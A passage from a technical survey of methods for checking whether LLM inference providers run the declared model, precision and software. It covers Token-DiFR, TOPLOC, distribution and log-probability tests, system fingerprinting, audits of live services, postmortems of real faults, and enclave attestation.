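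Each configuration answered 2,000 prompts with up to 512 tokens per answer. The paper reports about a million tokens per configuration, but its tables list between 380,000 and 810,000.

The results are given as AUC, the chance that a sample from a faulty run scores higher than a sample from an honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The table shows Token-DiFR's results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. The second number in each cell covers only thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest samples.

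| Tokens in the sample | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 | Wrong seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 / 0.792 | 0.832 / 0.537 | 0.528 / 0.499 | 0.9999 / 0.998 |
| 300 | 0.9993 / 0.977 | 0.922 / 0.587 | 0.556 / 0.498 | 1 / 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 / 1 | 0.979 / 0.718 | 0.624 / 0.498 | 1 / 1 |
| 3,000 | 1 / 1 | 0.998 / 0.930 | 0.702 / 0.498 | 1 / 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0.769 / 0.498 | 1 / 1 |

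The 0.9993 is the basis for the claim in the paper's abstract that Token-DiFR detects 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. A verifier that checks many providers needs to keep false alarms rare, so the 0.977 is more relevant. On the usual scaling for this measure, it means the test catches about 95% of the 4-bit samples, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 1%. That is still a strong result for a test that uses only text.

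Detecting the 8-bit cache takes thousands of tokens. The same conversion gives a detection rate of about 44% with 1,000 tokens and about 86% with 3,000. The test misses the temperature shift even at 10,000 tokens. The table's 0.498 (0.4975 before rounding) is the lowest possible value on the same scaling and means that the test caught no samples.

The samples are tokens drawn at random from many answers, so the 300-token figure may not apply to a single 300-token answer. For example, an answer that repeats a well-known text has few near-ties and would reveal less than a random sample.

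Token-DiFR did better on the two smaller models, detecting 4-bit weights with 100 to 500 tokens and the 8-bit cache with 1,000 to 5,000. Activation fingerprints need far fewer tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, four tokens were enough to separate 4-bit weights perfectly from honest runs, and sixteen gave a score of 0.998 for detecting the 8-bit cache with false alarms held to 1%.

### An honest run that scores worse than 4-bit weights

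Token-DiFR's results depend on which runs count as honest. The next table gives averages for Qwen3-30B-A3B, with every answer replayed on the reference setup. Hugging Face Transformers used a copy of vLLM's sampling rule, so its differences come from the model's arithmetic. All the faulty runs used vLLM on one H200.

| Run | Treated as | Average margin | Tokens that matched | Tokens outside the verifier's filters |
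|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, one H200 (reference) | Honest | 0.00 | 99.9% | 0.01% |
| vLLM, four H200s | Honest | 0.00 | 98% | 0.11% |
| vLLM, four A100s | Honest | 0.00 | 98% | 0.12% |
| vLLM, one A100 | Honest | 0.02 | 97% | 0.11% |
| Hugging Face, one H200 | Honest | 0.06 | 95% | 0.24% |
| 8-bit weights (FP8) | Faulty | 0.01 | 97% | 0.27% |
| 8-bit cache (FP8) | Faulty | 0.02 | 96% | 0.40% |
| 4-bit weights | Faulty | 0.05 | 93% | 1.14% |
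| Temperature 1.1 | Faulty | 0.00 | 99% | 0.40% |
| Wrong seed | Faulty | 0.27 | 85% | 0.01% |

Hugging Face Transformers ran the declared weights in the declared format on the same type of chip as the verifier, but its average margin was still 0.06, above the 0.05 for weights quantized to 4 bits. If the verifier used only the average margin, a threshold high enough to accept this honest change of engine would also accept the quantized model.

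The test can still separate the two, because the 4-bit run has almost five times as many tokens that the verifier's filters exclude, and these averages leave those tokens out. If each excluded token counts as a margin of 5, for example, the averages rise to roughly 0.11 for 4-bit weights and 0.07 for Hugging Face. Karvonen and colleagues could still detect 4-bit weights when they included Hugging Face among the honest runs, but the 8-bit cache became hard to detect. They therefore left Hugging Face out of their main results, which include the table by token count. They leave it to the user to decide whether such a difference is acceptable noise or a deviation worth flagging.

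This tolerance is mostly an advantage for a customer who cares about the quality of answers, because the provider can move to newer GPUs or update its engine without causing an alarm. But an inspector might want to find such changes when they are undeclared, and a test that treats differences in GPU type, GPU count and engine as noise is designed not to flag them.

In the running example, Token-DiFR should detect a provider that secretly stores Qwen3-8B in 4 bits, since the 4-bit run averaged 0.05 and every honest run of the model rounded to 0.00. But the four extra requests in a batch of sixteen would almost certainly pass as ordinary variation in load.

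TOPLOC is designed to accept the same kinds of change. Ong and colleagues replayed answers across A100 and RTX 4090 chips, one or two GPUs, and three kinds of attention code. None of the honest combinations exceeded the thresholds. The largest number of differing exponents was 28 out of 128, between two runs that both used FlashAttention-2. Replacing FlashAttention-2 with SDPA for the replay gave at most 16, so this measure does not reveal a change that Cankaya could detect even from a different GPU.

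A broad definition of honesty also makes some cheating harder to detect. The run with 8-bit weights on an H200 had a lower average margin than the honest run on an A100, so a provider with hardware close to the verifier's could use lower-precision arithmetic and still look more faithful than an honest competitor. The test missed the temperature shift for a similar reason. Margins at temperature 1.1 were smaller than those in some honest runs, so their average never reached the threshold.

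The amount of slack depends on the model. For the two 8B models, every honest run's average rounded to zero, and including Hugging Face made almost no difference. Karvonen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the larger model's noise came from its mixture-of-experts design or from the software. The type of chip can't be the whole explanation, because one A100 scored 0.02 while four A100s together scored close to zero.

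### Matching the provider's setup

The verifier can regain sensitivity by using the same GPU model, GPU count and inference engine as the provider, and setting the threshold only from honest runs on that setup. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this let Token-DiFR detect all the faults, including the temperature shift, within a few thousand tokens.

This works because checking more tokens shrinks the random part of a sample's average but not the systematic part, such as the 0.02 that separates the A100 from the H200. Matching the setup removes the systematic part. It also reduces the amount of fingerprint data needed. To detect the 8-bit cache with an AUC of at least 0.9999 (at under 1% false alarms), Activation-DiFR needed 30 bytes per token when the provider used an A100 and the verifier an H200, but only 0.375 bytes when both used an H200.

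A matched test might also expose an undeclared change of engine or GPU. If a provider declares vLLM on one H200 but secretly uses Hugging Face, and the verifier set the threshold using only runs of the declared setup, the margin would average 0.06 where the verifier expects almost zero. Judging by the spread in the paper's tables, about 1,000 tokens should be enough to notice. This would work only for models like Qwen3-30B-A3B. With the 8B models, the margins look the same whichever engine and GPU an honest provider uses, so they would not help a matched test detect a change in either.

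*EigenAI* (2026) describes a stricter form of matching, in which a service runs llama.cpp, another open-source inference engine, in a fixed environment and hashes each prompt with its logits and tokens. Over 10,000 runs, the hashes from two H100 machines always matched. Between an A100 and an H100, logits differed by about one ten-millionth. That difference would pass a tolerance test, but it changes every hash, so *EigenAI* proposes a separate pool of verifiers for each type of GPU.

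Some inference software can't reproduce its outputs exactly, even on the same machine. *SplitVerify* (2026) describes an engine that divides the attention computation between the CPU and the GPU, in a split that depends on timing. Unless the operator fixes the split, the engine's outputs are not reproducible bit for bit, but a token changes only when rounding flips a near-tie between candidate tokens. Token-DiFR would give such tokens small margins, so a tolerance test could still work if its threshold were set using honest runs of that engine.

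*SplitVerify* is a form of speculative decoding, in which a faster method drafts several tokens and the full model checks them together. Karvonen and colleagues have not tested DiFR on it. They propose that the provider record whether each token was accepted from the draft, drawn again after a rejection, or added after the full model accepted the whole draft. The verifier would also have to know how much noise to expect from an honest provider. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) measures how often rounding makes the result differ from plain decoding, and found no earlier abstract that reported this.

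### Where the threshold comes from

A verifier that tests one sample a day from an honest provider, with a 1% false-alarm rate, would raise three or four false alarms a year. It therefore needs a second step, such as testing a larger sample, before it accuses a provider.

Collecting honest runs on every acceptable GPU and engine is a lot of work. Karvonen and colleagues suggest instead using one reference setup, introducing a small known fault such as an 8-bit cache, and treating anything that scores lower as noise. This is practical for a customer, but it means accepting faults of that size. In the table of averages, 8-bit weights score lower than the 8-bit cache, so they might pass too.

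The cap on the margins matters almost as much as the threshold. The honest A100 run and the run with the 8-bit cache both had an average margin of 0.02, but the A100's average came from fewer, larger disagreements. One in a thousand of its tokens had a margin above 4.02, compared with 1.80 for the 8-bit cache. A low cap therefore lowers the A100's average more, which separates the two runs. In some cases, a well-chosen cap reduced the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five.

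A low cap also hides rare faults. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that, for 1% of tokens, chose at random between the model's two most likely tokens, regardless of their probabilities. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ordinary average did not detect the bug. When they set all but the largest 0.01% of margins to zero and averaged what was left, the test detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. They recommend running several such scores side by side, each suited to a different fault. Each additional score brings its own false alarms, so the verifier has to set each threshold somewhat higher.

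TOPLOC uses the same three limits for every model, so it needs no per-model calibration. Ong and colleagues report 100% accuracy with these limits, but they chose them after looking at the errors in the same experiments, so the result is weak evidence of accuracy on new models or hardware. They also found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, and think reliable detection might require the same GPUs and attention code on both sides. Karvonen and colleagues trained a detector on TOPLOC's measurements instead of using the fixed limits. It did detect the 8-bit cache, but needed more data than Activation-DiFR.

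### Replaying the whole text in one pass

DiFR and TOPLOC both replay the prompt and the answer in one prefill pass, which adds noise even if the verifier has the right GPU and software.

Suppose the provider in the running example receives a 100-token prompt and writes a 500-token answer in a batch of sixteen. During decode, it computes the new tokens in about 500 passes, using matrices of sixteen rows. The verifier computes all 600 tokens in one pass, using matrices of 600 rows. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) explains that decoding with a cache and recomputing everything are mathematically equivalent but add numbers in a different order.

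The cache carries these differences forward to later tokens. Ong and colleagues compared original and replayed values over answers of about 2,000 tokens and found that the errors grew only moderately as each answer went on.

This noise can be as large as that from a change of GPU. When Ong and colleagues generated text on an A100 and replayed it on an A100, up to 16 of the 128 exponents differed. When they replayed it on an RTX 4090, up to 18 differed. These are worst cases over a few hundred prompts, so the comparison is rough, but Karvonen and colleagues got a similar result with Qwen3-8B. The replay matched about 99% of tokens for the reference H200, the A100 and Hugging Face alike. The replay itself added enough noise to hide any effect of the GPU or the engine.

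Detecting small changes to the stack, or any change in batching, therefore requires the slower step-by-step replay. The faster replay is enough to detect 4-bit weights.

### Tests that need no seed

Many providers don't let customers set a seed or record internal values. If the model's weights are public, the verifier can still measure cross-entropy, which is how improbable the recorded tokens are on average according to its own copy of the model. A quantized model tends to choose slightly less probable tokens. Karvonen and colleagues found that this test needs five to ten times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect faults such as quantization, but it detected the temperature shift on Qwen3-30B-A3B that Token-DiFR missed.

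A provider can also cheat this measure easily. For Qwen3-8B, the average cross-entropy was 0.38 for honest runs and 0.40 with 4-bit weights. Lowering the 4-bit model's temperature to 0.89 reduced the average to 0.37, and detection fell nearly to chance. This did not work against Token-DiFR, whose average margin rose from 0.05 to 0.06.

Other tests compare whole distributions of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model. They then count how often pairs of answers have the same token (or, for live services, the same character) in the same position. If the two models are the same, a pair with one answer from each should agree as often as a pair from one source. Suppose two trusted answers agree at 12 positions on average, two answers from the service also agree at 12, and mixed pairs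 agree at 9. The test statistic is

12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6,

and it should be close to zero for identical models. To see how large it gets by chance, the verifier shuffles the answers between the two groups and recalculates it many times.

With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected quantized or watermarked models in a median of 77.4% of trials. It was much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services for Llama models and flagged 11.

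Cai and colleagues had less success with the same method. On smaller models, it detected quantization in fewer than 20% of trials, and usually in about 5%, the rate expected from false alarms alone. They also measured large distances between copies of the same model running on different inference frameworks, even with a reputable provider. A different software stack can therefore change the result of a distribution test, but the verifier cannot distinguish this from a change of model.

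*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The verifier generates 100 answers to the same prompt with its own copy of the model. It scores every answer, including the service's, by how far down the model's list of likely tokens the answer's tokens tend to be, then finds where the service's answer ranks among the 100. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks should spread evenly over 100 prompts. If they bunch at one end, the service is probably running something else. The provider has trouble recognizing the test because each prompt is sent only once and can be an ordinary question.

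Zhu and colleagues measured the test's power by raising the share of requests that a provider reroutes to a quantized model from 0% to 100% and averaging the detection rate over that range. For 4-bit versions of three models, the averages were 39%, 59% and 64%. For 8-bit versions, they were 5%, 5% and 13%, compared with a false-positive rate of about 5%.

Karvonen and colleagues say that Token-DiFR detects such 8-bit changes within a few thousand tokens. The two teams used different models, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the amounts of text are similar, since one hundred answers of up to 30 tokens make at most 3,000 tokens from the service. Most of the difference probably comes from the seed, which lets the verifier predict each token and check it instead of accepting any of many possible tokens.

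Distribution tests are even less sensitive to hardware. When Zhu and colleagues compared the same three models on an A100 and an A6000, their test flagged between 6% and 9% of trials, not much above the false-alarm rate. Formatting can affect the results more than numerical differences do. The test from Gao and colleagues flagged one service every time when it left out the space at the start of each answer, but only 21% of the time once the space was restored.

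*AgentProv* (2026) applies the same statistical idea to models that use software tools, comparing which tool the model chooses in each situation instead of what it writes. Because each situation has only a few options, any difference in the choices can be detected with enough samples. But rounding will rarely change which tool a model prefers, so a new kernel or a larger batch would be even harder to detect this way.

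## Evidence from services in use and from text alone

Most of the tests described so far took place in laboratories, where the same researchers controlled both sides of the comparison. Customers of live services have much less information.

### Five companies serving the same model

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues audited five companies that sell access to Llama-3.1-8B. They sent each company the same 2,000 prompts at temperature zero and collected about 500,000 tokens from each. They replayed the answers on their own copy of the model, with 16-bit weights, and averaged the Token-DiFR margins, which measure how far each recorded token scores below the token their copy would have chosen. For comparison, they scored four local runs the same way: one with 16-bit weights, one with 8-bit weights, one with an 8-bit cache and one with 4-bit weights.

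| Provider | Where its score fell | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Groq | Between the local runs with 16-bit weights and with an 8-bit cache | It advertises nearly 16-bit precision |
| SiliconFlow | Near the local run with 8-bit weights | It advertises 8-bit weights |
| Cerebras and DeepInfra | Further from the 16-bit reference | Both use an older chat template |
| Hyperbolic | Further from the 16-bit reference | None given |

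A chat template is the text that a provider's software wraps around the customer's message. It marks where each speaker's turn begins and usually adds a system prompt with general instructions. Karvonen and colleagues found by hand that Cerebras and DeepInfra use an earlier Llama template with an older system prompt. The verifier therefore replayed these providers' answers after a slightly different text from the one their models had received. This difference can shift the logits much more than rounding does, so a provider with exactly the right weights can appear to have compressed them.

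Karvonen and colleagues think the template accounts for a substantial part of the divergence but did not measure how much. Replaying the same answers with the older template could easily measure this. The researchers interpret a high score as evidence of a different specification, not of a worse model.

The audit gives almost no information about software or batching. Groq runs models on chips of its own design, about as large a change of hardware and software as a provider can make, yet it scored closer to the reference than a local run with an 8-bit cache.

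### Identifying the software from text

Token-DiFR treats differences between engines as noise. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (May 2026), Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues used these differences to identify the engine, attention code and GPU behind a known model from its text alone. They built 30 inference systems from four engines, six kinds of attention code and three types of GPU (H100, A100 and L4), and ran three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on each.

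Most prompts get the same answer from every system, so the researchers looked for prompts that leave the model undecided. One prompt asked Qwen2.5-7B whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. On an A100 with SGLang, the model gave "No" a probability of 62%. On an H100 with SGLang and different attention code, "Yes" and "No" were tied at 50%. On an H100 with NVIDIA's engine TensorRT-LLM, "Yes" led with 56%. These probabilities imply that the gap between the two logits went from 0.5 in favor of "No" to 0.25 in favor of "Yes". A BF16 logit between 16 and 32 can only change in steps of 0.125, so a few rounding differences are enough to reverse the answer.

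The full set had 6,950 prompts of four kinds, each aimed at a different part of the engine:

- 5,000 yes-or-no questions, which depend almost entirely on prefill
- 1,700 texts containing a rare string of characters that the model has to recall, which test decode
- 150 long texts containing a number to find, which make the engine split the prompt into chunks
- 100 requests to repeat a word or sentence 100 times, which make it reuse cached text.

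Wimbauer and colleagues turned each answer into a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of the requested repetitions that the model produced. They then trained a classifier to recognize the pattern of numbers that each engine, kind of attention code and GPU produces.

At temperature zero, the classifier identified every component correctly for all three models. The smallest sufficient set of prompts that Wimbauer and colleagues found had 113. About ten were enough to identify the engine, while the attention code and GPU needed close to 100. These results are less surprising because the classifier's training data included the same systems' answers to the same prompts, which, as the paper acknowledges, reduces the task to looking up a stored pattern.

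Random sampling makes detection much harder. The table gives the average accuracy over the three models, with 50 answers to each prompt at temperatures above zero.

| Component | Guessing | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 25% | 100% | 80% | 76% | 76% |
| Attention code | 17% | 100% | 71% | 58% | 46% |
| GPU model | 33% | 100% | 78% | 59% | 58% |

These results also depend on training the classifier at the temperature the service uses. When the two temperatures differed, accuracy for the GPU fell to between 34% and 42%, hardly better than guessing.

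A customer doesn't know the batch size either. Wimbauer and colleagues trained the classifier on batches of 32, 64 and 128, then tested it at temperature zero on batches of 256, where accuracy ranged from 68% to 99%. They call the drop marginal, which is fair for Qwen2.5-7B, where accuracy was at least 94% for every component. But for Qwen3-4B, accuracy for the GPU fell from 100% to 68%. In a live service, the batch size also changes from one pass to the next, and none of the experiments reproduced that. Wimbauer and colleagues also didn't try to infer the batch size, so the method doesn't help a verifier looking for the four extra requests in the running example.

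### Why the verifier needs copies of every candidate

Nobody can predict whether a particular engine and GPU will produce "Yes" or "No" for a nearly tied question. The classifier has to learn this from examples, so the verifier must build every system the provider might be using and run the prompts on each one. Running the full set of prompts on 30 systems produces 208,500 answers per model, even at temperature zero. Wimbauer and colleagues used only one version of each engine. If an update changes the answers, the verifier would need both the old and new versions.

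This is feasible for open-weight models on open-source engines but, as Wimbauer and colleagues point out, not for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because outsiders can't run their weights and engines.

Confirming a declaration should take less work than identifying an unknown system. A verifier can check whether a provider runs Qwen3-8B in vLLM on A100s by building that one system and comparing its answers with the provider's. It still needs to build a few other systems to learn how much disagreement a wrong one would cause.

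### Identifying the software from logits

Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, had earlier identified GPUs and software from a model's logits, the scores it gives to possible next tokens, instead of from its text. They asked a known model for random words, so that many tokens would have similar scores, and recorded the 256 highest logits at each position. They split each 32-bit logit into its sign, exponent and fraction, and trained a classifier on the resulting patterns.

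With Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier chose among 18 combinations of three GPU models, two 16-bit number formats (BF16 and FP16) and three kinds of attention code. It was right 83.9% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. It made mistakes only among the nine FP16 combinations. FP16 has three more bits of precision than BF16, which probably makes the combinations harder to tell apart.

Zhang and colleagues then ran SGLang on rented servers and queried it as a customer would. The classifier identified which of 16 combinations was in use, including whether two GPUs shared each matrix, with 99.1% accuracy. Accuracy was about 96% in tests with chips from AMD and Amazon.

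Few customers could repeat this, because the classifier used 256 log-probabilities per position and the commercial services in Cai and colleagues' survey returned at most twenty. The classifier also needs reference data from the model being tested. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on some language models and tested it on others, it recognized the number format in only 23% to 60% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing.

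Batch size was a bigger obstacle than in the later work with text. Zhang and colleagues could distinguish hardware only if the reference data came from the same batch size, so a verifier would need separate reference data for each common size. Wimbauer and colleagues partly avoided this problem by training on several batch sizes at once, which favors patterns that don't depend on any one size.

Zhang and colleagues also reported that some different systems gave identical results. Changing the CUDA version made no measurable difference to an image classifier on an RTX 8000, and they could not distinguish that GPU from an RTX 2080 Ti. This agrees with Cankaya's finding that some software updates and GPU changes leave every bit of the output the same.

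### Comparing a service with its own past

A customer without the weights or the provider's software can still check whether a service has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, describes a very cheap way to do this. The customer sends "x" every hour, requests one token of output, and records the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. Individual values fluctuate with server load, so the customer averages each token's value over many requests and compares the averages from two periods. If two tokens average −0.70 and −1.20 in one period and −0.75 and −1.35 in the next, they have moved by 0.05 and 0.15, and the test statistic is the mean of these changes, 0.10.

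In the laboratory, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. But the experiment's 290 altered models differed only in their weights, which were changed by fine-tuning, deleting some weights or adding random noise. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the method detects software changes, such as a new kernel or engine.

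Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (each a model as sold by one provider) for over four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, and 34 of these affected open-weight models. They also asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but what those changes were is still not known outside the companies. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

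The alarm threshold suggests that most of the flagged changes were not routine kernel updates. The monitor compared two adjacent days and flagged a change only if the statistic exceeded 1.0 and was far above its usual level. A shift of 1.0 in a log-probability changes the probability by a factor of 2.7. When Cooper and colleagues moved models between GPU types, the gap between the top two logits typically shifted by about 0.06. So the monitor was probably detecting new weights, different prompts or heavy quantization. It would hardly detect batching, because each period covers a whole day, with both busy and quiet hours.

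Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues reached through OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. A follow-up method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only text. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first, because at a temperature near zero even a small change in the model can break such a tie. To find these prompts, the researchers send random inputs three times each and keep those that produce more than one first token. If a prompt used to produce two first tokens about equally often and later always produces the same one, the service has probably changed.

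Chauvin and colleagues tried this method on 131 endpoints from 34 providers. For most endpoints, they found enough tied prompts with fewer than 1,500 requests. A service that reproduced its outputs exactly would give the same first token all three times, so most of these services apparently don't reproduce their outputs exactly. The method would stop working if providers adopted batch-invariant kernels.

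### How much honest services vary

Providers also leave many settings undocumented, such as default temperatures, penalties for repeated words and system prompts. *API-TAIL* (October 2026) describes a test that treats all of these as legitimate and looks only for providers that answer some requests with a different model. The verifier uses its own copy of the model to score how unlikely each answer is. It then adjusts the assumed temperature until the average answer looks normal, and counts the answers that are still very unlikely. The threshold comes from 16 to 19 honest configurations.

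The test rarely raised false alarms on 26 endpoints that appeared honest. With 200 requests, it usually detected simulated cheating in which a provider replaced 10% of its answers with another model's. However, it detected none of this cheating when the substitute was an earlier Qwen release served with default settings on the developer's own platform. It detected 69% when the same release came from another provider, so detection depended more on how a company served the substitute than on which model it was.

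Two older tests, by Gao and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues, detected nothing at 10% replacement once they had to accept the same range of honest settings. Detecting undeclared software is even harder, because numerical differences between engines are usually smaller than the effect of a system prompt. *API-TAIL* also accepts 8-bit weights as honest, so it isn't meant to detect a change of precision.

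Whether text reveals 4-bit weights depends on the prompt. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a test with a very small Qwen3 model in which 42% of queries revealed the 4-bit version when the prompt allowed many different answers. When the prompt allowed few answers, the rate was 6%, about the same as the false alarm rate.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ventor-QTest* that text can't prove which component of a service changed or whether anyone intended the change. They add that a provider can recognize the verifier's prompts and route them to a faithful copy while serving everyone else something cheaper. Keeping the prompts secret only delays this, because the provider sees each one when it arrives. A prompt consisting of the letter "x", sent every hour, would be especially easy to recognize.

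### Faults that came to light

Providers rarely explain what changed in a service, so the best-documented cases are accidents. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described three overlapping faults that had made its Claude models worse since August.

- **Misrouted requests.** From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer prompts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change in load balancing on August 29 made it worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour.
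- **Corrupted output.** On August 25, a misconfiguration on servers with TPUs (Google's AI chips) began to give high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
- **A compiler bug.** On the same day, Anthropic deployed new code for choosing tokens, which exposed a fault in the software that translates programs for TPUs. A fast, approximate search for the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only at certain batch sizes and in certain configurations. It could lose the most likely token altogether.

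Anthropic learned of the problem from users. Its own evaluations missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The compiler bug was especially hard to trace because it came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic also wrote that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, but customers had no way to check this claim.

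Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops Kimi K2, had released the model's weights, and other companies were serving it with uneven results. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each company and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service. It checks how often the model calls a software tool in the same cases, and whether the calls follow the required format. The first measure is noisy. When Moonshot compared its own service with itself, the agreement score averaged 84% for one version of the model, so it accepted scores above 80%.

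In November 2025, Groq scored 69.5% on that version and Nebius 50.6%, while ten other companies passed. Groq had done well in the audit of Llama services that month, so a company's good result on one model is weak evidence about how it serves another. Several companies passed the agreement test but formatted their calls correctly only about 72% of the time.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer who tried to reproduce Moonshot's results on vLLM found innocent causes for this kind of failure. Moonshot's service had made 1,286 valid tool calls, and vLLM made 218. One cause was that vLLM, as a security measure, discarded a setting it didn't recognize, so the prompt lacked the marker for the start of the model's reply. Another was that vLLM converted empty messages into a format the chat template couldn't handle. A third was that the code for reading tool calls rejected some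 that were only slightly irregular.

After the main fixes, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007 (the article's text gives 971). Most of the remaining failures were calls to tools that weren't included in the request. Moonshot's own service blocks these with a component that limits which tokens the model can choose, and vLLM had no equivalent at the time. The companies with scores of about 72% may also have lacked such a component.

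In 2026, Moonshot AI replaced the test with a broader set of benchmarks. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the strange results users had reported to wrong sampling settings, but also describes widespread differences between Moonshot's service and others. The new set includes long math problems, which reveal cache faults and damage from quantization that short tests miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

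A second decline in Claude's quality, in March and April 2026, occurred without any change to the models or the software that ran them. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, its coding application had lowered the default amount of reasoning, and a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for more than an hour. A new instruction to write shorter replies also reduced scores on one evaluation by 3%.

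### Whether recomputation would have caught them

The answer depends on what the verifier replays. It can rerun the exact tokens that entered the model with the declared software, or it can start from the customer's message, apply the correct template and settings, and use a separate implementation that it trusts.

| Fault | Exact tokens, declared software | Customer's message, separate implementation |
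|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests (Anthropic, 2025) | Yes, with enough samples | Probably |
| Corrupted output (Anthropic, 2025) | Yes | Yes |
| Compiler bug (Anthropic, 2025) | Not reliably | Yes |
| Missing marker in the prompt (Kimi K2) | No | Yes |
| Wrong sampling settings (Kimi K2) | Yes, if the provider declared the right ones | Yes, unless the difference is small |
| Tool calls rejected after generation (Kimi K2) | No | Only by comparing the tool calls too |
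| Changes to the coding application (Anthropic, 2026) | No | Only by rerunning the application too |

Detecting the misrouted requests depends mostly on the number of samples. If every misrouted request gave a mismatch, a verifier would have needed 373 random checks for a 95% chance of finding one when 0.8% of requests were misrouted, and 18 checks in the worst hour. A customer who replayed only their own requests might have found nothing, because Anthropic's routing tended to send the same user back to the same server. About 30% of the people using its coding application had at least one request misrouted.

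A more faithful replay could have missed the compiler bug, because Anthropic was running the compiler that it would have declared. A verifier using the same compiler at the same batch sizes might have reproduced the wrong result and recorded a match. The bug was erratic, so the verifier might instead have recorded a mismatch, but it couldn't have relied on that. A separate implementation would have kept the most likely token and shown a large margin wherever the provider's run had lost it. Anthropic's engineers had a short program that showed the bug on TPUs and gave correct results on ordinary processors.

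In Karvonen and colleagues' test with a simulated sampling bug that affected 1% of tokens, Token-DiFR needed about 10,000 tokens to detect the bug, and did so only with a score that concentrates on the largest margins. For Claude, any such test would also have required Anthropic's weights.

With Kimi K2, a verifier that replayed the recorded tokens would have confirmed that the provider ran the right weights on the right software, even though the customer's service was broken. The marker was already missing from the recorded prompt, so comparing that prompt with a correctly formatted one would have exposed the fault without recomputation.

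## Checking a service whose weights and prompts are secret

Providers of closed models don't share the weights or much of the other information needed for a replay. Their customers don't see all the text that the model processes, because the provider adds a hidden system prompt and often hides the model's reasoning. An inspector might have the authority to demand everything, but weights are easy to copy once they leave the provider's premises, and a full batch includes other customers' requests.

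The provider can instead let trusted hardware on its own premises recompute the request, or prove mathematically that it did the right computation. It can also change the arithmetic so that runs of the declared setup always give identical outputs, which would make either kind of check simpler. Researchers designed most of these methods to catch a provider substituting a cheaper model. Whether the methods would also reveal a new kernel or four extra requests in a batch depends on their tolerance for rounding noise.

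### What a chip can attest

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area that prevents the machine's operating system, other software and administrators from reading or altering the program running inside it. When the enclave starts, the processor hashes the software loaded into it and signs this hash, called the measurement, with a key certified by the chip maker. The verifier then checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one it expects. This procedure is called remote attestation.

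If the provider runs the entire service inside enclaves, the measurement identifies the stack directly. Any update to the measured software changes the hash, even if the outputs stay identical in every bit, as Cankaya's A100 outputs did in the move from CUDA 12.8 to 12.9. Attestation would also expose an engine edited to run nine rows with the settings for eight. The measurement doesn't include the batch size, because it changes with the load. But an attested engine could count the requests in each pass and sign the count, and the provider could not falsify the count without changing the measurement.

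This approach requires GPUs with enclave support. Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that on an H100, the enclave reduces throughput by 2.9% with 64 requests in flight and by 15.4% with one. *IMMACULATE* puts the reduction at about 20%. Song adds that the approach does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

A verifier also learns little from a measurement without knowing which software it corresponds to. If the engine is secret, someone the verifier trusts has to read the code and confirm its hash. Otherwise, the verifier can tell only whether the software has changed since an earlier measurement.

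Above all, the verifier has to trust the chip maker. According to Song, this means trusting the maker's root keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to side channels (leaks through things like timing). Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, rely on enclaves but leave attacks on them out of scope, and *EigenAI* lists enclave integrity as an assumption. None of these papers tests how hard an enclave is to break. That is a serious gap here, because the provider owns the machines, can open them up, and has plenty of time.

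Rival states may not accept a signature from a chip maker based in one of them. They could instead put ordinary GPUs in a room that both sides guard, bring in the weights and records, and let out only the result of the replay. Both sides would then rely on the guards rather than the chip maker, and all the exact tests on identical hardware would still work.

### Recomputing a few layers at a time

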